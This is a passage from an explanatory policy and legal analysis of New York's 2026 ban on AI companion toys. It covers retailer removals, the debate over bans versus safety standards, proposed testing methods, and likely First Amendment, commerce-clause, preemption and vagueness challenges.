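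Nearly everyone in this dispute wants the toys tested, but they disagree about whether companies should sell them before there is an agreed test.

### Responses to the signing

In March, The Toy Association described New York's bill as a ban combined with a study committee. Lawmakers cut the study in May, so the signed law keeps the ban, which the association opposes, without the study, which was closest to what the association says it wants. The association might well have opposed the original bill too.

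The association was also part of an industry coalition in talks over two California bills that would cover all companion chatbots rather than single out toys, according to a June update from the Canadian Toy Association.

Miko responded more fully than most toymakers. It told Giella that it shares New York's commitment to protecting children, supports clear standards and is working to comply with state laws. It also said its robot outperforms "leading general-purpose AI models" on the company's internal child-safety benchmarks. That is a low standard, because the companies behind those models mostly don't let young children use them.

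Rachel Franz of Fairplay was the most strongly opposed, saying on December 4 that there is "no place for AI toys in children's lives," as Verghese reported. R.J. Cross of PIRG was more tentative, saying in a statement quoted by Tangermann that there was no consensus yet on how, or whether, AI should be part of children's lives. Cross also welcomed Amazon's help in slowing things down.

Common Sense Media supports both the toy ban and rules for chatbots used by minors. Its chief executive, James Steyer, backed the ban at the signing, and in June he had called New York's separate bill on chatbots and minors "a model for other states to follow," according to Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). That bill lets companies keep selling chatbots to children if they leave out certain features.

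Child development researchers also differ in emphasis. The developmental pediatrician Jenny Radesky, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein and Dana Suskind, a professor of pediatrics and surgery, joined the coalition that asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales. The Cambridge researchers who filmed children with Gabbo called for safety standards. The positions are compatible because the coalition would let sales resume after independent testing.

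Outside the toy industry, most of the general arguments against bans come from earlier disputes over chatbots. Governor Newsom warned in his 2025 veto that young people need to learn to use AI safely, and New York's Business Council objected to cutting minors off from useful online tools. Both arguments are stronger for a 15-year-old using a chatbot for homework than for a three-year-old playing with an AI toy.

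### The letter to Amazon and eBay

Retailers had started removing toys before Hochul signed the law. Mortimer reported that by November 7 Amazon was taking down a plush toy sold under the name Luocute, after a journalist asked about it. Later that month, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the products PIRG had flagged.

On November 23, a coalition of more than 155 groups and experts told Amazon and eBay that this wasn't enough. According to Verghese, the letter asked the companies to:

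- suspend all listings of toys with built-in generative AI chatbots that sellers market to children under 16, or that such children are likely to use;
- keep them off sale until independent tests show they are safe for children's minds and privacy as well as their bodies;
- remove listings that present a chatbot as a child's friend, and correct contradictory age labels;
- warn people who had already bought the toys, and offer refunds.

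The first request is much broader than New York's ban. Its age limit is higher, it includes chatbots that have no memory and ask no emotional questions, and whether it covers a toy depends on the toy's likely users as well as its marketing.

Amazon's first response covered only the products the coalition had named, which it said it had removed while it reviewed the claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report. Removing single listings doesn't work very well. Amazon took down one of those products, a plush bunny, but the British group Alliance 4 Children said it was back after 48 hours under a different seller. Amazon then removed the second listing too.

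Amazon next announced a much broader measure on December 2, requiring brands to get approval before they sell AI toys, EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026) reported. Amazon also said it wouldn't sell the toys in California once that state's ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. It will probably do the same for New York in February.

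The removals were incomplete at first. In *Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys*, Hale (2026) reports searching Amazon's US store on December 3 and still finding AI toys labeled for children. The search took place only a day after the announcement, so it is weak evidence about how well the policy will work.

eBay's answer came on December 4. The company said it now prohibits "toys designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot," according to Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. The words "or advertised" cover an adult gadget that a seller pitches to toddlers. "Companion" is a weaker word, and a seller might try to get around it by calling the chatbot a tutor.

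Amazon and eBay both answered well before the coalition's Christmas deadline, and eBay largely met the first request. Fairplay still wants Amazon to extend its removals worldwide and publish its approval process. Neither company's public statement mentioned refunds.

Walmart told Giella that it has controls to block AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Either the toys it removed in November got past those controls, or Walmart introduced them afterward.

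### The argument for a pause

Supporters of a pause argue first that the toys could do lasting harm. If a chatbot toy disrupts how a three-year-old learns to trust people, taking the toy away later may not repair the damage. A child who had to wait for toys that turned out to be harmless would have missed only one kind of toy among many. The coalition said, "These products should be shown to be safe before they reach children."

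The evidence for lasting developmental harm is thin, since nobody has followed children who use these toys at home for even a year. The argument for waiting is that lasting harm would be worse than a delay, and it would be weaker if the toys had large, proven benefits. They don't so far, although waiting could hurt some families if, for example, a robot could help autistic children practice social skills. Loss of privacy is a clearer case of harm that is hard to undo, because no one can take back a child's conversations once a stranger has copied them.

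The record strongly supports the second part of the argument, that no accepted safety test exists. Parents who want a safe chatbot toy currently have no label they can trust. Steyer complained in January that companies had not tested the toys on children "in a realistic way," according to Klein. The industry's guidelines were still in development in late November. Miko cites its own benchmarks and a kidSAFE certificate, but it held that certificate when it left thousands of audio files open to the public.

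Supporters also point to what happened when chatbots reached teenagers before lawmakers had rules for them. In December 2025, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal told toymakers that many AI toys "use the exact same AI systems" that had endangered older children (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys*, 2025). They accused the companies of pushing those systems on the children least able to recognize the danger.

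The timing supports them. Companies were selling AI toys widely enough by 2025 for PIRG to include them in its yearly report for the first time, and New York's ban starts in 2027. Privacy law is an exception, since COPPA is older than any of these toys. But the comparison with teenagers is weaker evidence about the harm itself, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot for hours at night is in a very different situation from a four-year-old who asks a toy panda for a story.

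For five years, New York's law is stricter than the coalition's principle, because no toy that meets the law's definition can return to the market by passing a test. The law becomes much laxer than the principle in 2032, when the ban simply expires.

### The argument for standards

The first argument for safety standards is that a ban is unfair to safer products. The text published by the New York State Senate bans an AI companion with excellent filters on the same terms as one that explains how to light a match.

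This is true, but it assumes that a toy is good if it says nothing unsuitable. The sponsors worried most about simulated friendship, and by that measure a lovable companion that never said anything unsuitable might be the worst toy of all. Many chatbots that don't act as companions also fall outside the ban. The objection applies better to Amazon, which removed Miko along with GoLabs and Alilo, even though PIRG's researchers had noted improvements in the Miko 3 and got explicit answers from the other two companies' toys. Amazon at least offers a way back through its approval process, though it's unclear what that will involve.

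A second objection is that if the better-known brands leave New York, parents who still want a talking toy might buy a worse, unbranded one from an overseas vendor that ignores the law. The bunny that returned in 48 hours makes this plausible. Yet obscure vendors already supplied most of the AI toys that the coalition found on Amazon, so the ban wouldn't create that problem, and a vendor that ignores a ban will probably ignore a safety standard too. The advantage of a standard is that approved toys would stay on the shelves, giving parents less reason to look elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how badly families want the toys, which nobody seems to have measured.

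Parents might also hand a child a phone with an ordinary chatbot on it. This could be worse than a chatbot toy, because the chatbot's instructions weren't written with a small child in mind, or better, because a parent is more likely to stay in the room. Other parents may simply buy a toy without a chatbot.

The objection about incentives is harder to dismiss. If a company can't sell a companion toy in New York however good it gets, the New York market gives it no reason to improve the toy's filters. Two companies made progress while they could still sell their toys. FoloToy's Kumma bear improved greatly between PIRG's two tests, and PIRG found in 2026 that the Miko 3 was less likely than before to protest when a conversation ended. Parents can also turn off the Miko 3's chatbot entirely.

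The ban doesn't remove every incentive to make the toys safer, though. Roughly five in six Americans live outside New York and California, and a company that wants Amazon's approval will need some evidence that its toys are safe. Lawmakers will also decide in 2032 whether to extend the ban, and they are more likely to let it lapse if the toys have become safer. The open market didn't make every company improve, either, since Alilo's bunny failed again a year after PIRG exposed it.

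A mandatory standard would have worked better on Alilo than publicity did, because the company would have had to pass a test before selling any more of its toy bunnies. Voluntary guidelines from a trade group would be much weaker, because established toymakers are more likely to follow them than obscure vendors are.

### What a standard would have to measure

Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compared Amazon's new screening to the kind it might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. A laboratory can check whether a life jacket floats, and the result will still hold next month. A chatbot toy is harder to test because its answers vary, its software changes and some of the suspected harms take months to appear.

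A useful standard would need several different tests:

| What to measure | A possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Thousands of long conversations, many of them pretend play | Rare failures take a very large sample to find |
| Replies to an upset child | Recordings of small children saying they are sad, scared or hurt | Experts may disagree about the best reply |
| Pressure to keep playing | Hundreds of goodbyes, with a count of objections | The count doesn't show whether children stay longer |
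| Recording and security | Capture the toy's internet traffic and try to reach its data | A tester can miss a flaw |
| Effects on development | Follow children who use the toy at home | Takes a year or more |

The first test needs far more conversations than any consumer group can hold without automation. For a regulator to be 95% sure that a toy fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 risky questions, the tester must ask about 3,000 questions without a failure, assuming the tries are independent. At one question a minute, that takes 50 hours. But filters tend to fail late in a conversation, so the tester needs 3,000 separate conversations of perhaps twenty minutes each, or 1,000 hours in total. Software could play the child and run many of these conversations at once, while people check a sample of the results.

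Even then, somebody has to decide how many failures are acceptable. If 10,000 toys each give 50 replies a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 replies means five bad replies a day across all the toys. That might be tolerable if the failures are rude jokes, and unacceptable if they tell a child where to find bleach. A sensible standard would set separate limits for different kinds of failure, with almost no tolerance for the dangerous ones.

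It would also have to penalize toys for refusing too much. Otherwise a company could pass by making its toy change the subject whenever a child mentions a feeling, as Gabbo did when a three-year-old said, "I'm sad."

Emotional attachment is the hardest risk to set a standard for. Common Sense Media concluded that the toys it tested create attachment "through deliberate design features," and testers can measure such features by counting how often a toy claims to love the child, brings up old conversations or objects to a goodbye. A regulator could use these counts to ban the most manipulative designs now, but only studies of children can show what level is harmless. The lack of that research is therefore a problem for supporters of standards as well as supporters of the ban.

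A certificate would also have to expire when the toy changes. Otherwise a toy bear could pass in June and its maker could switch it to a cheaper language model in July. The standard could require a new test after any change to the model or its instructions. An independent tester should buy toys anonymously from time to time, in case a company sends the laboratory a safer version than it sells.

All of this is possible with current technology, and the tests of speech and security could probably be ready well before 2032. Their cost would be harder on a startup with one toy than on Mattel. Enforcing them would also require a regulator with authority over what toys say, and the acting head of the CPSC has said the agency isn't a content regulator.

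### Other states and the toymakers' next move

Some advocates want more bans without waiting for a standard. On December 3, Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* (2026) reported that consumer advocates were urging states to ban AI toys for children, arguing that the public "cannot rely on corporations" to decide whether such products are safe. Amazon's reversal supports both sides of that argument. The company acted faster than most governments, but only after outsiders had tested the toys, and it could change its policy again without a vote.

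A bill in the Pennsylvania House would impose a three-year moratorium, according to Giella. J. Paul Wright, co-chief executive of Alliance 4 Children, said New York and California had "shown real courage" but stood almost alone, and called on the British government to use its existing powers.

No toymaker appears to have announced by early December that it would leave New York or redesign a toy because of the ban. Miko's remark about complying with state laws comes closest, and it could mean either. The company might argue that its robot isn't an AI companion, since the Miko 3 had very little memory when PIRG tested it in 2025. That would be harder to argue because Miko markets the robot as a "companion" that helps children express their feelings, which is the sort of language the attorney general would quote to show what the company designed it to do.

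The switch that turns off the chatbot might not be enough either, because the law bans selling a toy with an AI companion and has no exception for companions that parents can disable. Miko could instead sell New Yorkers a version of the robot with the companion permanently removed, which would still have the stories and lessons.

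## Whether the ban could be overturned in court

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over New York's ban or California's. The technology industry has been much quicker to fight limits on social media. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued New York on November 13 over a law requiring websites to display warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It also sued that month over the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalized feeds for minors (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). In California, Meta, TikTok and Google are challenging a ban on addictive features for children (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*).

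Many chatbot toys come from small or anonymous vendors that can't easily pay for a constitutional case, which may be why no one has challenged the toy bans in court so far. Amazon and eBay could afford a case, but they have already removed most of the toys.

A toymaker could sue before being penalized and ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case continues. It would have to show irreparable harm. A federal appeals court made that easier to show in August, in a case about Tennessee's parental consent rules for social media. Batchelder (2026) wrote in *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* that lost free speech and compliance costs a company can't recover both count as irreparable harm. That court's rulings don't bind judges in New York. An early win might also help only the company that sued. An April order against an Arkansas social media law protects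 only NetChoice's members, according to *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (Mealey's, 2026).

California's ban may be harder to challenge in advance, because it relies on lawsuits by families and a judge can't order every family in the state not to sue. A toymaker would probably sue the state's attorney general, who can likely enforce the ban through a separate law.

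Free speech looks like the strongest objection to New York's ban, and the only one with a serious chance of success under current law. Legal commentators don't seem to have ranked the objections to the toy bans, but most of their writing on chatbot laws is about free speech. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* predicted free speech challenges to California's 2025 chatbot law. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both that law and California's toy ban, raised possible constitutional problems while the 2025 bill was in committee, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

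### Is a toy's conversation protected speech?

The First Amendment limits how far a state can restrict speech, including speech to children. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot toy's replies are speech, and then whether New York is restricting that speech or regulating the toy as a product.

Toymakers would start with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court gave games the same protection as books and films, rejecting California's argument that games are different because the player takes part in the violence. It also held that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

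Nobody writes a chatbot's replies in advance, as people do with a video game's dialogue. This difference came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought over his death. The company compared its chatbots to computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). It argued that the First Amendment barred the claims because they challenged expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead and said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage."

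Conway also found that the company could rely on its users' own right to receive the chatbots' "speech," according to a news report on the First Amendment website of MTSU, a university in Tennessee. A toymaker could make the same argument about the rights of children and their parents, even if a court decided that the toy itself expresses nothing.

*Garcia* is a weak precedent for either side. It was an early ruling by one trial judge in Florida, and the parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed it. The free speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that she was wrong. A Georgia state court had instead suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* In October 2026, the parties in a lawsuit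 over a shooting at Florida State University were still arguing over whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Scholars disagree mostly about authorship. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* described the view that a language model's output isn't speech because the model puts words together by probability, without intending to communicate anything. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argued that the output is speech, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what answers AI may give. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly asked whether a company that hands its decisions to an AI tool is still expressing anything.

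A toymaker has a better claim to authorship than the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, because someone at the company invented the panda's character, much as a writer does for a puppet show. But the company can't predict what the panda will say, and it would probably deny that the advice about matches was its own message.

### Does the ban restrict speech or a product?

New York could ban a talking doll because its battery catches fire. The ban would also stop the doll from talking, but the state's reason would have nothing to do with what the doll says. The chatbot toy ban is harder to defend in this way because a plush panda that is banned with an AI companion is legal without one.

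The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law restricts speech because of its content if it applies only to certain topics. A toymaker could argue that the emotional questions and personal dialogue in New York's definition are topics, since a toy that talks for hours about dinosaurs can stay on sale. It would also quote Governor Hochul's complaint at the signing that the toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas," which makes the law harder for the state to defend.

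New York would answer that the ban regulates product design and doesn't favor one opinion over another. A company could still put the same story, joke or lesson in a toy that doesn't simulate a relationship, and memory is a technical feature rather than a message. A similar argument succeeded in August 2026, when a California judge refused to block that state's law on addictive feeds. The judge ruled that personalized feeds for minors are a "mirror" of the users' own interests rather than free speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). A toy that bases its conversation on what a child told it in earlier conversations also partly reflects the child's interests, although it answers in its own words.

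The choice between these descriptions would probably decide the case, because it determines how much the state has to prove. The results in the last column are predictions, since no court has ruled on a law like this one.

| How the court sees the ban | What New York would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on speech because of its content | A compelling reason, and no workable option that restricts less speech ("strict scrutiny") | The ban falls |
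| A limit on a product's design that also affects speech | An important reason unrelated to the content, and a burden not much greater than necessary ("intermediate scrutiny") | Close, but the ban probably survives |
| An ordinary product rule | Any rational reason | The ban survives |

New York would struggle under strict scrutiny because the Court in *Brown* required strong evidence of harm. California had studies linking violent games to aggression, but the Court wanted proof that the games caused it. The Court also noted that the measured effects were small and about the same as those of Bugs Bunny cartoons. New York has less evidence than California had, at least on emotional harm, where the studies are few and small.

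The evidence of explicit talk is much stronger, and the state has more freedom to restrict such talk. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check users' ages. But New York's ban isn't limited to toys that talk about sex. A toymaker would also cite the October law on chatbots used by minors, which doesn't ban any toy, as proof that the state had a less restrictive option.

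*Brown* would cause the state two further problems. The Court faulted California for singling out games while leaving other violent entertainment alone, and New York similarly lets children talk to the same AI character on a tablet. California allowed parents to buy the games for their children, but New York's ban has no such exception, so parents can't buy the toys in shops even if they have read all the warnings.

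The state's best reply is that *Brown* was about stories, and that a toy companion that remembers a four-year-old and asks for attention is something new. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed that the California law was invalid, warned in that case against assuming that a new technology is the same as an older one. New York could also argue that it has only paused sales while people study the toys, though this would be more persuasive if lawmakers had kept the official study in the bill.

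### What courts have done with other child safety laws

Courts have recently ruled both for and against laws restricting minors' use of the internet. Judges blocked Virginia's limits on social media in February 2026 (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*) and Arkansas's social media law, Act 900, in April (Axios, *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law*, 2026). In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law requiring app stores to check ages and get parents' consent, comparing it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door (The Texas Tribune).

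States have also won. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. The technology site Techdirt, where Masnick and Gellis write about NetChoice's cases, blamed the result on moral panic and complained that the court had ignored evidence that the picture was more complicated. Masnick and Gellis also expected courts to apply the *Paxton* ruling beyond pornography. If they are right, New York's chances have improved since 2025.

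All of these laws affect apps or websites where people read what other people have written, so a judge who blocks one protects millions of human speakers as well as a company. A chatbot toy carries far less speech between people, so the state could lose most of the social media cases and still have a decent chance of winning one about toys.

### Can New York bar toys made elsewhere?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have long read this as a limit on state laws that interfere with that trade. A law that favors local businesses over out-of-state ones is almost always invalid. If a law treats both alike, a challenger must show that its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

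The text of New York's ban published by the New York State Assembly makes no distinction between companies located in the state and those located elsewhere. The ban restricts a toymaker in Brooklyn more than one in Texas, because the Brooklyn company can't make the toys at its own factory, even for sale in other states.

A toymaker could still argue that the ban controls business outside New York. Chatbot toys run on shared software, so a company might find it cheaper to remove the memory from every toy it sells than to make a separate version for New York. California's different definition adds to the cost.

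*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, including pigs raised in other states. It imports nearly all of its pork, so most of the cost fell on people outside the state. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it affects how people do business elsewhere.

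The justices disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits, and five of them thought the pork producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. That leaves toymakers a small opening to make the same argument. But toymakers can more easily keep their products out of one state, because they know the delivery address on every online order, while a farmer can't easily tell which pigs will end up in California. Amazon has already said it won't sell the toys in California after that state's ban begins, which suggests that selling state by state is practical.

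The objection would be stronger if New York tried to punish a sale made entirely in New Jersey. The words "in this state" probably exclude such a sale, so a court would be more likely to limit how the ban is applied than to strike it down.

### Does federal law already override the ban?

A federal law can override, or "preempt," a state law through an explicit provision or because the two conflict. Two existing federal laws have clauses that a toymaker might cite.

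The first is in consumer product safety law, at 15 U.S.C. § 2075. When a federal safety standard covers a product's risk of injury, a state generally can't address the same risk with a different requirement for the product's design or contents. Toys have a mandatory federal standard, ASTM F963, and a ban on built-in AI companions looks a lot like a design requirement.

A toymaker's case against the ban is weakest on whether the federal standard addresses "the same risk." That standard deals with physical hazards such as small parts, magnets and batteries, not with explicit talk or emotional dependence. CPSC officials have described these other risks as outside the agency's job, so a toymaker can hardly argue that the agency has already dealt with them.

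This could change before 2032. The private standards body behind ASTM F963 can revise it, and under federal law a revision becomes mandatory unless the CPSC finds it doesn't improve safety. If the body added rules for AI toys, toymakers could argue those rules overrode New York's ban. The argument would probably work only for the risks that the new rules covered.

The children's privacy law COPPA has a narrower clause, which bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with its treatment of the same activity. A toymaker could point out that COPPA lets a company store a child's conversations if a parent consents, while New York bans toys that remember them. But COPPA sets conditions for collecting data and doesn't give anyone a right to sell a product. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the clause doesn't block state claims that are consistent with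 COPPA. New York's ban has no rules on data, so this looks like the weakest preemption argument.

### Trump's order and the bills in Congress

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It calls for a single national policy and created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order can't cancel New York's ban by itself, because a president can't repeal a state law.

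The order also treats child safety differently. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists "child safety protections" first among the areas where states could keep their own rules. That exception may not protect state laws from the task force's lawsuits, because it expressly applies only to the legislation the White House was told to propose. Frieth's *Judge Halts Colorado AI Law After First Amendment Challenge* reports that the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. There is no sign that the department plans to challenge a toy ban, and doing so would be awkward for an administration that has promised to leave child safety to the states.

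Congress could override the ban, but none of the main proposals appears to have passed by early December 2026:

- In June, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The White House offered that month to support federal online safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws, Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported.
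- In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers the most advanced AI models. Its sponsors had narrowed its effect on state laws, according to Capitol Releases, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.
- A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

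The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't affect chatbot toys, because it regulates the companies that develop the most powerful models, not shops that sell toys. The Senate draft is a bigger threat to the ban if its final wording covers every state law on AI. New York would then have to rely on an exception for child safety, and the ban's survival would depend more on the wording of that exception than on *Brown*.

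Any bill still pending in January has to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Smith expects that the change could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state rules.

### Is the definition too vague?

A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it however they like. Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates businesses and carries only civil penalties, as New York's does, and less when it restricts speech. The vagueness objection therefore depends partly on whether the court finds that the ban restricts speech.

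Several terms in New York's borrowed definition of an AI companion are unclear, including "emotion-based" and "prior interactions." A toymaker facing large daily penalties can fairly object to having to guess what these terms mean.

Courts have recently taken vagueness complaints seriously. Mealey's reported that the Arkansas judge found parts of Act 900 likely too vague because they made platforms strictly liable for practices that cause addictive behavior in minors. In *Brown*, Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts would have struck down California's video game law for vagueness alone.

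New York's definition depends on what the maker designed the toy to do, which the maker knows, while the Arkansas rule depended on how children reacted, which a company can't fully know in advance. The Supreme Court accepted wording similar to New York's in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), when it upheld a local rule on items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. California's ban may be easier to attack on this ground, since it covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and people's social needs vary widely.

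Some products will be hard to classify under any definition. Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, chose its replies from thousands of scripted lines but could bring up details from a conversation weeks later, according to the California Assembly's privacy committee. It is hard to say whether a doll like that would be an AI companion in New York. But a few borderline cases don't usually make a law void, and a company whose bear remembers a child and asks whether the dentist was scary can't get the law struck down because another company's doll is hard to classify.

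A court worried about the wording could also choose the narrower reading instead of striking down the ban. A federal judge might ask New York's highest court to settle what "prior interactions" means. If that court decided that the phrase covers only memory from one session to the next, the ban would survive, but any toy that keeps no memory of the child once switched off could stay on sale.
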